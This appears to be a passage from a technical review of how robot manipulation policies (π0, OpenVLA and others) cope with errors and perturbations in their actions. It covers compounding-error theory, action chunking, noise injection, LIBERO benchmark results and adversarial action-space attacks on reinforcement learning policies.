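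Foster and colleagues also show that learning from fixed recordings can avoid error that grows with the square of the horizon. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the network can represent it, and one network is used for all time steps, the policy's shortfall in reward relative to the demonstrator grows at most linearly with the horizon. If the total reward available is fixed, the shortfall doesn't grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between policy and demonstrator did not widen in longer episodes.

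*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that this result carries over poorly to robot arms. The result depends on the policy reproducing the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when choosing between left and right but practically impossible when the output is a number such as 0.4137. OpenVLA makes exact matches possible again by rounding actions into 256 bins. Over the full range from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so rounding can shift an action by about 0.004, and the paper shows that such small errors can also compound.

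### Exponential growth in continuous control

How fast small errors compound depends on stability. Run the same system twice, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and executed actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. Simchowitz and colleagues call the system exponentially stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-j}\,\|u_j-u'_j\| .$$

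Any difference between the two runs shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ per step, whatever caused it, so the definition directly covers perturbations from outside, unlike the bounds above. In a stable loop, a constant bias $b$ moves the robot at most $Cb/(1-\rho)$ from where it would have been, and the effect of a single spike shrinks toward zero. The one-dimensional model in the previous section is the case $C=1$, $\rho=1-k$.

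The difficulty is that the loop in question contains the learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can be unstable even if the robot is stable without any control and also stable under the demonstrator's control. For some such systems, any learning method that returns a smooth policy without memory ends up with an error of at least a constant times

$$1.05^{T} \times (\text{the best achievable error on the demonstrations}),$$

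up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 154 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is about 1,800. (A policy may add random noise to its actions without escaping the result, provided that the noise doesn't depend on the state.)

The construction uses two possible worlds that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and in the relevant part of the state space the demonstrations move only along the second. For one choice of the parameter, an error in the first coordinate of world A would grow by 20% per step if a coupling to the second coordinate didn't pull it back. In world B, the error shrinks by 5% per step and changes sign each time. A policy that does nothing is safe in both worlds. But a policy that copies the demonstrator along the second coordinate cancels the coupling, so it has to control the first coordinate itself.

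If it responds with $a$ times the error, the error is multiplied at each step by

$$1.2 + a \ \text{ in world A}, \qquad -0.95 + a \ \text{ in world B}.$$

Choosing $a=-1.2$ removes the error at once in world A and more than doubles it at every step in world B. With the best compromise, $a=-0.125$, the error grows by 7.5% per step in both worlds, so an error of 1 millimetre grows to 3.7 centimetres after 50 steps.

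If the system may be unstable without control, the factor rises to $2^{T}$, about a thousand after ten steps. In the worst case, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid it.

Few robot arms resemble world A or world B. Ordinary recordings show which way the arm moves when it receives a command, so a policy trained on them doesn't have to guess the direction. The theorem proves that errors can grow exponentially in systems that look harmless, but it doesn't show that this happens on LIBERO. In the accompanying simulation, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in actual runs rose, and purely random actions eventually kept the system closer to its target than any learned policy did. A good fit to the recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy can recover.

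Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain behavioural cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can help too. For instance, a policy with a memory can try one of two corrections and switch to the other if the error doesn't shrink. In their simulation, policies that generate actions from random noise did better than a plain network, and executing chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

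### When action chunks help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses stability to explain why a robot can do better by observing less often. A policy that observes at every step can react badly at every step, and each bad reaction contributes to the next. The policy can't react while a chunk of actions runs, and the deviation shrinks during that time if the robot and its controller are stable on their own.

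The chunk must be long enough for this shrinking to outweigh the damage done at the next decision. For example, if a decision can multiply a deviation by 5 and the uncontrolled system shrinks it by 20% per step, the chunk needs at least 8 steps, because $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$ is the first power of 0.8 below one fifth. In the theorem, the required length likewise grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the policy and the system. Once a chunk is long enough, the total error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

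This works only if the robot executes the chunk. In Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues' tests on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training a policy to predict further ahead made much less difference. Chunks performed very badly on a simulated running robot, which is unstable without constant control.

A robot arm meets the condition if its actions specify target positions, because earlier deviations then fade. If its actions specify displacements, as in LIBERO, deviations persist while the rest of the chunk runs, so $\rho$ is 1 and no chunk is long enough for the theorem to apply.

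Measurements are consistent with this. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small random error to the translation part of one action and tracked how far the arm then departed from an unperturbed run. The study covers twelve simulated manipulation tasks built on robosuite and matches the error's size to the policy's typical error. In one version, the remaining actions ran unchanged. In the other, the policy computed a new action at every step, with the same random draws in the perturbed and unperturbed runs so that only the injected error could make them differ.

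In most states, errors neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank. Where the result was clear, errors grew more often than they shrank when actions were replayed unchanged, and letting the policy react seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. At the median growth rates for replayed demonstrations, an error would grow by 24% over 24 steps in a task with a can and by 50% in one with a square nut. Most of the growth came early, perhaps partly because robosuite's controller takes two or three steps to turn a wrong command into its full displacement.

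This is the closest any of this work comes to directly testing recovery from an injected action, and it suggests that correction is slow. If a policy removed a tenth of its error at each step, 8% would remain after 24 steps, and the drop should be easy to see. If it removed a fiftieth at each step, 62% would remain. Goyal tested single-task policies and NVIDIA's general-purpose model GR00T N1.5, but not π0 or OpenVLA.

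Chunks nevertheless help on LIBERO, so the stability theorem can't fully explain their benefit. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on camera images from several steps earlier. Averaged over LIBERO's 90 short tasks, the delayed policies succeeded at least as often. One reason is that human demonstrators react late, so the image from ten steps earlier predicted their action better than the current image did. Another is that a delayed policy, like a chunked one, doesn't respond immediately to its own latest error.

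When perturbations come from outside, longer chunks can help or harm. They could only do harm in the previous section's calculation, under the assumption that every correction helps. But if a policy reacts badly when displaced, a chunk also suppresses those bad reactions. Which effect is larger depends on the policy and on how far the perturbation has pushed it.

### Noise during the demonstration

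The other remedy is to add random noise to each of the demonstrator's actions before the robot executes it, which is itself an action-level perturbation. The robot drifts off course and the demonstrator steers it back, so the dataset includes recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea into a training method that sets the noise level so that the noise imitates the trained policy's own errors. With human demonstrators and a physical robot grasping objects in clutter, the method performed 62% better on average than behavioural cloning.

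Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that such noise prevents errors from growing exponentially even when the robot is unstable on its own, provided that the demonstrator can stabilise it. If half the recordings are clean and half are noisy, the total error grows at most in proportion to the task's length. Noise works because it enters through the actions, as a policy's mistakes do, so both push the robot in the same directions. The directions in which errors grow fastest get the most data.

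When noise is added during demonstrations, the dataset must record the action the demonstrator intended, without the noise. On the simulated running robot, recording the noisy action was catastrophic at a noise level that shifted each component by about 0.4, while recording the intended action under the same noise improved the policy. Some demonstrations must also be free of added noise, because the noise shifts the average path and a policy trained only on shifted paths reproduces the shift.

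The proof assumes smooth dynamics, but contact between a gripper and a bowl is not smooth. The noise must also push the robot as far as the bias would. In the one-dimensional model, if the demonstrator corrects a tenth of the error per step, a bias of 0.03 leads to a displacement of 0.3 units. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 per step to reach that distance routinely. With weaker noise, the demonstrations would show recoveries from smaller displacements.

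### Does this theory explain why actions are fragile?

Guo and colleagues found that π0's success rate fell to 52.4% with action noise of 0.05 and to zero at 0.1, whereas research on action-robust reinforcement learning often uses noise of 0.1 or more. Their explanation draws on *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine and colleagues, 2020), which restates the quadratic and linear bounds. They argue that errors accumulate quadratically with the horizon in a policy trained on a fixed dataset, but only linearly in online reinforcement learning, "since interaction allows partial correction".

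The bounds don't support a claim this strong. They limit the damage from the policy's own mistakes, which occur at rate $e$ in the demonstrator's states. Noise added after the policy chooses its action doesn't change $e$. Counting every perturbed action as a mistake doesn't help, because $e$ is then 1 and the bound is $T^2$, far more than the damage possible in any episode.

The linear bound in Levine and colleagues requires training to supply the right action for each state that the learner itself reached. Interaction during the test doesn't separate the two bounds, because both kinds of policy see new images after they act and can correct. Reinforcement learning with a simulator can train a policy directly against disturbances, as Guo and colleagues point out, and that may be why such policies tolerate more noise.

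The theory also cannot be used to rank action noise against image noise by how much harm each does. A corrupted image makes the policy choose wrong actions, which raises $e$ itself, so the bounds apply more naturally to image noise than to action noise. If compounding made action errors disastrous, it should do the same for errors caused by corrupted images. Moreover, the classic bound is linear for the policies Guo and colleagues test, because they measure success rates.

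These bounds are also worst cases. A stable control loop damps both its own errors and injected ones, and none of these theorems predicts that a particular policy will collapse between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1.

Distribution shift still helps explain poor recovery. The policy receives the same observation whether its own error or a perturbation moved the gripper four centimetres off course, and the demonstrations seldom show the way back. This is enough to expect poor recovery, without any claim that errors grow quadratically or exponentially. It also implies that training on demonstrations with noise added to the executed actions, but with the intended actions recorded, should produce a policy that withstands more bias and more spikes than training on the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

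## Random perturbation tests on manipulation models in simulation

Both studies named RobustVLA measured how well unmodified VLAs perform with random errors in their actions. Guo and colleagues tested five kinds of error at one strength each, and Zhang and colleagues tested Gaussian noise at three strengths. Their only shared setting was Gaussian noise of 0.3, under which π0 completed 31.4% of its episodes in the first study and 18.4% in the second.

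### Five perturbations at one strength each

Guo and colleagues ran publicly released versions of π0, OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO with the benchmark's official settings. They applied 17 perturbations one at a time, five of which change the executed action. The table shows those five and the external force. The third column gives the root-mean-square error that each adds to a component per step.

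| Perturbation | Setting | Error per step | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | ±0.04 | 0.023 | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| Constant bias | 0.03 | 0.03 | 23.0% | 11.8% |
| Extreme-value flips | probability 0.05 | 0.22 or slightly more | 52.7% | 21.6% |
| Sudden spikes | probability 0.05, size 1 | 0.22 | 51.7% | 22.2% |
| External force | 200 newtons | not comparable | 37.1% | 15.0% |

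Without a perturbation, π0 completed 96.0% of its episodes. *ε̃* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists a published LIBERO score of 76.5% for OpenVLA. OpenVLA therefore started lower, and it also lost a larger share of its successes when perturbed. Under flips, for example, π0 kept 55% of its successes and OpenVLA kept 28%.

The table has no error margins, but Guo and colleagues also ran the models with BYOVLA, and those results give a rough idea of the chance variation. BYOVLA edits irrelevant parts of the camera image, so it should not help against action errors. On OpenVLA, the scores with and without it differ by 0.7 to 1.3 points in the five action tests. A gap of about one point, such as the one between flips and spikes, is therefore too small to interpret.

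The rows cannot be used to rank the perturbations by danger, because each shows the result at only one setting and the effects at other settings are unknown. A bias of 0.01 might do no harm, and spikes with a probability of 0.2 might make every episode fail. The bias test also covers only one direction, because an offset of +0.03 always pushes the gripper the same way along each axis. Reversing the sign on the vertical axis could produce quite a different success rate.

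The external force comes at random intervals of 40 to 50 steps, so a short task, which averages 154 steps, includes about three shoves. π0 succeeded more often under these shoves than under the constant bias, although the bias shifts each command by only 1.5 millimetres. The bias affects every step, whereas dozens of undisturbed steps separate the shoves.

Guo and colleagues also compared π0 with π0-FAST, which has the same pretrained vision-language network but predicts its actions as a sequence of tokens instead of generating them by flow matching. π0 scored 5.1 points higher on average across all perturbations, and π0-FAST's success rate fell faster as the action errors grew. Guo and colleagues conclude that generating actions from random noise makes a policy more robust. The comparison is fairly well controlled because the models share a network, but Zhang and colleagues found that other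 designs can do at least as well.

### Gaussian noise at three strengths

Zhang and colleagues added a new Gaussian offset to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They tested each model from 50 starting situations for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, so each success rate is based on 2,000 episodes and has a standard error of about one percentage point.

| Model | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 |
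|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 77.5% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| OpenVLA | 53.6% | 39.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.4% | 52.3% | 20.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT doesn't use flow matching, yet it did better than π0 at every strength. Flow matching is therefore not necessary for tolerance to noise. (The lead of OpenVLA-OFT may have another cause, since Zhang and colleagues used its official version but ran π0 in LeRobot, a separate open-source code library.)

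The difference in code may also explain why π0 scored 13 points lower here than in Guo and colleagues' test at the same noise level. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. The two runs may also differ in the trained weights or in how many actions the robot executes before the policy receives a new observation. The two studies' results for OpenVLA are closer, at 7.4% and 11.7%.

Noise harmed performance most on the long tasks. At a noise level of 0.3, π0 completed 21.4% of the episodes in LIBERO-Spatial, 17.2% in LIBERO-Object and 29.0% in LIBERO-Goal, but only 6.0% in LIBERO-Long. Guo and colleagues also found that action errors harmed π0's performance more on the long tasks.

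We would expect this from the argument about compounding errors, but there is a simpler explanation. Most of LIBERO's long tasks are two short ones in a row, such as putting one object and then another into a basket. If the robot is as likely to succeed at each half as at a short task, its chance of completing both is the square of its success rate on short tasks.

| Model and noise | Average of the three short suites | Square of that average | Measured on long tasks |
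|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 0.1 | 82.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| π0, 0.2 | 48.1% | 23.2% | 25.6% |
| π0, 0.3 | 22.5% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 0.1 | 89.0% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 0.2 | 57.7% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 0.3 | 25.9% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

For two of the models, the squares are within seven percentage points of the measured rates in every row, and within four in all but one. The second half of a long task therefore seems to be about as hard for them as the first. If position errors kept growing throughout the episode, the second half would go worse and the measured rates would fall clearly below the squares. The fit is worse for OpenVLA, where the square is 31.6% and the measured rate is 46.0% at a noise level of 0.1.

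### How fast the policies correct

In the calculation where the policy removes a constant fraction of its error per step, the bias causes a larger error than the Gaussian noise only if that fraction is below about 2%. π0 scored lower under the bias (23.0%) than under the noise (31.4%), which suggests that it corrects its errors slowly.

OpenVLA shows the opposite order, with 11.8% under the bias and 7.4% under the noise. The 4.4-point gap is well above the variation between repeated runs. It suggests that OpenVLA corrects faster than 2% per step, which is plausible for a model that receives new camera images before every action. But faster correction did not make it more robust overall. OpenVLA may aim less accurately, so that a smaller added error makes it miss.

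Zhang and colleagues' test at 0.1 gives a second, cruder estimate for π0. If a grasp succeeds when the gripper is within 1.5 centimetres of the object's centre along one axis, and π0 would have succeeded 96% of the time without noise, then its 77.5% success rate means that the gripper was within that margin in 81% of episodes. If the errors are normally distributed, the typical error is about 1.15 centimetres. An arm that never corrected would accumulate that much error in about 110 steps. If π0 removed 2% of its error per step, the typical error would be 0.55 centimetres, and nearly every grasp would succeed.

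This estimate overstates the position error because it attributes every failure to that error, while some must come from a turned wrist or a wrong gripper command. The results on long tasks are also evidence that the arm makes some corrections. Together, these points suggest that π0 does correct, but too slowly to remove much of the error before it closes the fingers. Goyal's measurements suggest the same for other policies, since most injected errors neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank.

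### Spikes and flips act like Gaussian noise of the same size

In Zhang and colleagues' test, π0's success rate fell 24 points as the noise level rose from 0.2 to 0.3. In Guo and colleagues' test, π0 scored 31.4% at a noise level of 0.3. If its success rate fell equally fast there, it would have scored about 50% at 0.22, the root-mean-square size of the spikes. Its measured success rates were 51.7% with spikes and 52.7% with flips. By this estimate, a few large jumps reduced success about as much as continual noise of the same root-mean-square size.

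Judging by the scores, the software that ran the tests probably produced spikes in both directions, although the printed formula has only upward ones. Upward spikes alone would raise the average action by 0.05 per step, or by about 0.04 after clipping if the commands are spread evenly over their range. Both figures exceed the 0.03 of the bias test, and the spikes would also add jitter, so they should have done more harm than the bias. But both models succeeded about twice as often under spikes as under the bias.

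By the same reasoning, if every flip had set a component to 1, the average push would again have been about 0.05 for commands that average zero, and the success rate should have been below 23.0%. The flips probably went to both extremes, so some of them commanded the gripper to open while it was holding an object. The more likely reason they did little harm is therefore that each command was so short.

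### Uniform noise and the strength sweep don't fit

The uniform noise is far more harmful than its stated size would suggest. Its standard deviation is 0.023, less than a quarter of that of the weakest noise in Zhang and colleagues' test, yet success rates under the uniform noise were 14 points lower for π0 and 28 points lower for OpenVLA.

In Guo and colleagues' strength sweep, π0's success rate fell to zero at 0.1, where Zhang and colleagues measured 77.5%. Guo and colleagues don't name the type of noise in this sweep, but it may have been uniform, since 63.5% at 0.04, 52.4% at 0.05 and zero at 0.1 form a plausible curve. It can't be Gaussian, because π0 still succeeded 31.4% of the time under Gaussian noise at 0.3. A constant bias is also unlikely, because a bias of 0.03 reduced the rate to 23.0%.

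But uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058. If the software redraws it at every step, it should do much less harm than Gaussian noise of 0.3, not more.

π0 coped fairly well with Gaussian noise of 0.1, so an overreaction to tiny random offsets can't explain the result. A policy that went badly wrong after tiny offsets would also go wrong after larger ones. Noise added before the software converted the action to the controller's units wouldn't explain it either. The usual conversions multiply each component by the spread of the training actions, which is at most 1 for actions between −1 and 1, so the offset would shrink.

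Two explanations remain. The software may have drawn the uniform offsets once per episode and kept them, which would turn the noise into a bias with a random direction, or the real offsets may have been several times larger than stated. The table shows what each explanation would mean for the three results.

| Stated range | π0 | If held all episode: chance that all three displacement offsets are below 0.03 in size | If redrawn but 7.5 times larger: standard deviation |
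|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.04 | 63.5% | 42% | 0.17 |
| ±0.05 | 52.4% | 22% | 0.22 |
| ±0.1 | 0% | 3% | 0.43 |

If the offsets were held constant throughout each episode, a wider range would leave few episodes with a tolerable bias, and a range of ±0.1 would leave almost none. This fits the order of the results and explains why uniform noise did less harm than the bias test, in which every component was always off by 0.03. The Gaussian noise, however, must have changed during the episode, because a fixed offset of around 0.3 would have stopped nearly every attempt.

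The larger offsets fit the results even more closely. Their standard deviation of 0.22 equals the size of the spikes, and the two success rates are almost the same, at 52.4% and 51.7%. But the factor of 7.5 is chosen to fit the results, and nothing in the published description suggests it. Holding each offset for about 56 steps would have a similar effect, because an uncorrected arm would then drift as far as it would under fresh offsets 7.5 times larger. A long action chunk could hold the offset this way for π0, but not for OpenVLA, which produces one action at a time and shows the same anomaly.

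Guo and colleagues' published code should show when the software draws the uniform offsets and how it scales them. Until someone reruns the test with both versions, the result at 0.1 is poor evidence that π0 fails under 5% noise. Their contrast with action-robust reinforcement learning is also weaker, because π0 still completed more than three quarters of its episodes under Gaussian noise of 0.1.

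### A bias from the policy's own starting noise

π0 and π0.5 also push their own actions in one direction, because each chunk leans the way its starting noise happens to average. This noise is a grid of random numbers, with one row per action and one column per component, and ten numbers in a column typically average about 0.32 above or below zero.

A derivation by Lee and colleagues shows why the chunk leans. Suppose that, for a given image and instruction, the correct action sequences follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ between time steps. An ideal flow-matching model then turns the starting noise $\varepsilon$ into

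$$y = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon .$$

The average deviation from $\mu$ over the chunk is a positive multiple of the noise's average, plus a remainder independent of that average. A nonzero average in the noise therefore carries over to the actions instead of averaging out. The formula also predicts that reversing the sign of the noise reverses the average deviation. In the trained models, a noise sample and its negative produced average deviations in almost exactly opposite directions, with cosine similarities between −0.99 and −0.93.

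The column averages make up only 10% of the squared size of the starting noise in π0.5, but they caused 62% of the variance that the noise produced in the actions. This makes sense because successive actions in a demonstration tend to resemble each other, so the model preserves a shared shift and suppresses jitter.

To find out whether the lean matters, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average from each column before π0.5 generated its actions, without retraining the model. Over 2,000 LIBERO episodes, the success rate rose from 93.8% to 96.7%, which removed nearly half of the failures. The control tests rule out the simplest alternative, that less noise is better in general:

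| Starting noise of π0.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8% |
| All values reduced by 5%, which removes 10% of the squared size | 93.5% |
| A random pattern over time removed, also 10% | 93.4% |
| Column averages removed, also 10% | 96.7% |
| Column averages removed, rest enlarged to restore the original size | 96.8% |
| No noise at all | 95.7% |

Only the part of the noise that pushed a whole chunk in one direction clearly did harm. This supports the calculation's main prediction, that a small error in a constant direction can matter more than a larger one that keeps changing, and the doubts about how Guo and colleagues implemented their noise don't apply here. The push is much less persistent than a constant bias, because π0.5 draws new noise after executing five actions.

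### Newer models

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 or GR00T N1.7. Lee and colleagues ran both models on *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), a benchmark with 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks, where π0.5 scored 71.8% and GR00T N1.7 75.8%. The alterations affect the camera view, lighting, background, image quality, instruction wording, object layout and the arm's starting posture, but none changes an action after the policy has issued it.

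The altered starting posture is the closest of these tests to an action perturbation, because it also puts the arm somewhere unfamiliar. π0.5 completed 70.0% of these episodes and GR00T N1.7 completed 61.8%, compared with 93.8% and 95.5% on ordinary LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 21.7%, although it was the best of the three unmodified models under Gaussian action noise. A policy can evidently tolerate a lot of jitter around a familiar path and still fail when it starts far from one, so these scores are a poor predictor of how the newer models would handle a bias or a series of spikes.

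## Perturbations searched for the greatest harm

A searched attack estimates a policy's worst-case performance, rather than the average performance that a random test measures. An optimiser tries many perturbations within a size limit and keeps the most harmful one.

The one-axis model shows how far apart the two can be. If the policy removes a fraction $k$ of its position error per step and the perturbation adds $d_t$ at step $t$, the error after $T$ steps is

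$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-k)^{T-t}\, d_t .$$

If no single offset may exceed $\epsilon$, the error is largest when every offset has the full size and the same sign. The search therefore ends at a constant bias, and the error settles at $\epsilon/k$. Guo and colleagues drew their uniform noise from the range ±0.04. With $k=0.1$, random offsets from this range leave the gripper about 0.06 centimetres off, while the worst sequence leaves it 0.4 centimetres off. With $k=0.02$, the errors are 0.1 and 2.2 centimetres, and the larger one exceeds the clearance for grasping a five-centimetre object.

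The worst case depends on how the perturbation is limited. If the limit applies to the total over the whole episode, the most harmful perturbation is a spike that uses all of it just before the robot's fingers close, because the policy partly corrects anything earlier.

The direction of a perturbation also matters on a real arm. The bias test on LIBERO covered only one of 128 possible sign combinations, and even trying the other 127 would be a simple form of search.

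### Myopic and look-ahead attacks

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared attacks limited at each step with attacks limited over several steps. They attacked policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their attacker can change the policy's actions, read the network's weights and run a copy of the simulator.

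The myopic attack treats each step separately. With $r(s,a)$ as the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat a_i = a_i + \delta_i$ as the executed action, it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p \,\le\, b}\; \Big[\, r(s_t, \hat a_t) + \sum_{i>t} r(s_i, a_i) \Big] .$$

The sum covers the rest of the episode on the assumption that no further perturbation follows. The look-ahead attack chooses a sequence of perturbations over a window of $H$ steps:

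$$\min_{\|(\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H})\|_{p,q} \,\le\, B}\; \Big[ \sum_{t \le i \le t+H} r(s_i, \hat a_i) + \sum_{i>t+H} r(s_i, a_i) \Big] .$$

The norm in this limit measures the size of each step's perturbation and then combines the sizes over the window, so the attack can use much of the budget $B$ on one step and little on another.

Neither attack has access to the true reward function, so both use the policy's own network as a stand-in. A trained policy gives high probability to actions that earn high reward, so both attacks push towards improbable ones. The look-ahead version also runs a copy of the simulator ahead, computes a perturbation for each step and divides the budget among them. It applies the first perturbation, subtracts its size from the budget and plans again. In the published pseudocode, the copy runs on the policy's unperturbed actions, so the planning determines how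 to divide the budget but does not calculate how one perturbation could make the next more harmful.

The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with two engine commands. Other experiments used a two-legged walker with four joints and three other walking or running robots. To make the comparison fair, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues set the myopic budget to $b=B/H$. On Lunar Lander, $B$ was 3, 4 or 5 and $H$ was 5 or 10, which gave the myopic attack a budget of 0.3 to 1.0 per step. Lunar Lander commands range from −1 to 1, so even the smallest of these budgets is ten times the bias in the LIBERO test.

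The results are shown as box plots of ten episodes each, without a table of losses, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the size of the differences. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the lander's reward. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, and the look-ahead attack reduced the reward severely. Random perturbations with the same limit generally did the least harm. The advantage of looking ahead shrank at large budgets, where both attacks did about as much damage as they could. A policy that withstands the myopic attack at some budget may therefore still fail when the same budget is distributed more effectively across the steps.

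Attacks that spread their budget over time usually did more harm than attacks that concentrated it in a few strong bursts. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues explain that bursts leave the policy time to recover. After a burst had switched off the lander's vertical thrusters, the policy could fire them again before the craft hit the ground. This resembles the difference between bias and isolated spikes, but the comparison is imperfect. In the Lunar Lander episode they plot, the concentrated attack had stopped by step 30 while the spread-out attack continued, so the spread-out attack also delivered more perturbation in total. The lander also has no single moment, like when the fingers close, at which a burst would leave no time to recover.

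Total reward can be a misleading measure of harm. Under attack, one type of policy kept the lander hovering and burning fuel, so it lost reward for hundreds of steps. Another type crashed immediately, which ended the episode before it had lost much reward. Hovering can therefore look worse than crashing, although a success rate would count both as failures.

### Steering a robot to the attacker's goal

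In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the attacker can read the network. They trained a second policy to output the perturbation. This policy was rewarded for bringing the robot closer to a place the attacker chose and penalized whenever the robot reached its own goal.

The robots, a simple point-like vehicle and a two-wheeled car, drove around a simulated plane. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a new pair of goals appeared whenever the robot reached either one. The table gives the average number of goals per episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

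| Input to the attacking policy | Point robot: attacker's goals | Point robot: own goals | Car: attacker's goals | Car: own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal | 11.1 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus the robot's sensor readings | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The attack worked better without the sensor readings, probably because the extra inputs made training harder. On the point robot, four of five training runs succeeded without the readings and only two of five with them. An intruder who can read and alter the command channel may therefore not need the sensors, if a working copy of the system is available for training. The car results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

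Some policies resisted the attacks much better than others. Across 20 separately trained car policies, the attacker earned less reward the more often a policy's commands were already at −1 or 1. Clipping may explain part of this, since pushing a command of 1 upwards has no effect and reversing it takes a perturbation larger than 1. The evidence is a correlation, though, and policies that drive at full power may differ in other ways. A robot arm would probably get little protection from this effect. Its gripper command usually sits at one end of its range, but its displacement commands are small during the final approach to an object, when an error matters most. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues also point out that constant switching between extremes would wear out real hardware.

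They then tried three ways to train the policies to resist attack. Training the policy and the attacker together from scratch failed, as did training a new policy against an already trained attacker. Only fine-tuning an already competent policy under attack worked. Under attack, the fine-tuned policy reached 6.0 of the attacker's goals per episode, down from 10.8, and 5.7 of its own, up from 1.0. Without an attack, however, it reached 9.4 of its own goals instead of 11.5.

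The attacking policy stayed fixed during this fine-tuning. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues expect an attacker to need retraining once its target has changed substantially. The 44% drop therefore shows resistance to one known attacker, and a newly trained attacker might recover some of the difference.

### A fault that lasts the whole episode

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation at every step, which a worn motor does not do. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, searched for a fault that stays the same throughout. It multiplies each joint's torque command by a constant factor:

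$$\hat a_{t,i} = (1+\delta_i)\,a_{t,i}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon=0.3$, each motor delivers between 70% and 130% of what the policy commands. The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate faults, combines them into new ones and retains those that lower the average reward. It needs only a simulator and can run without access to the policy's weights.

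On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, this method found more harmful faults than random search or numerical gradients did in the same computing time. Faults with $\epsilon$ of 0.3 or more reduced the reward considerably. At 0.5, the worst fault strongly altered three legs and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the gait. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, none of the methods found an effective fault. Otomo and colleagues conclude that Humanoid is robust, but the searches may also have failed because its 17 joints, compared with Ant's eight, create too many combinations to try.

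Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, used the same kind of fault to compare three online reinforcement learning methods with three offline ones. Online methods let the policy try actions in the simulator and learn from the results. Offline methods train it on a fixed set of recordings, as imitation learning does, except that the recordings include rewards.

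In the random condition, each episode had a randomly drawn fault that stayed fixed until the episode ended. In the searched condition, differential evolution searched for the most harmful fault over 30 generations, with 90 candidates per generation for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The limit was 0.3 for HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and 0.5 for Ant. Each score is the total reward averaged over 1,000 episodes and then over three methods. The offline policies learned from recordings of an expert policy.

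| Robot and training | No fault | Random fault | Searched fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah, online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Hopper, offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper, online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| Ant, offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant, online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

On HalfCheetah, testing only with random faults would favor the policies that are more vulnerable to the searched fault. The offline policies still scored higher than the online ones under random faults, but under the searched fault they kept less than 6% of their normal reward, while the online policies kept 58% on average. Among the online policies, those trained with PPO kept 88% and those trained with SAC kept 37%.

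The spread of the random scores suggests that random testing would seldom find a fault as harmful as the searched one. For TD3+BC, one of the offline methods, the HalfCheetah score under random faults averaged 9,034 with a standard deviation of 2,337. The searched fault reduced the score to 1,227, more than three standard deviations below that average.

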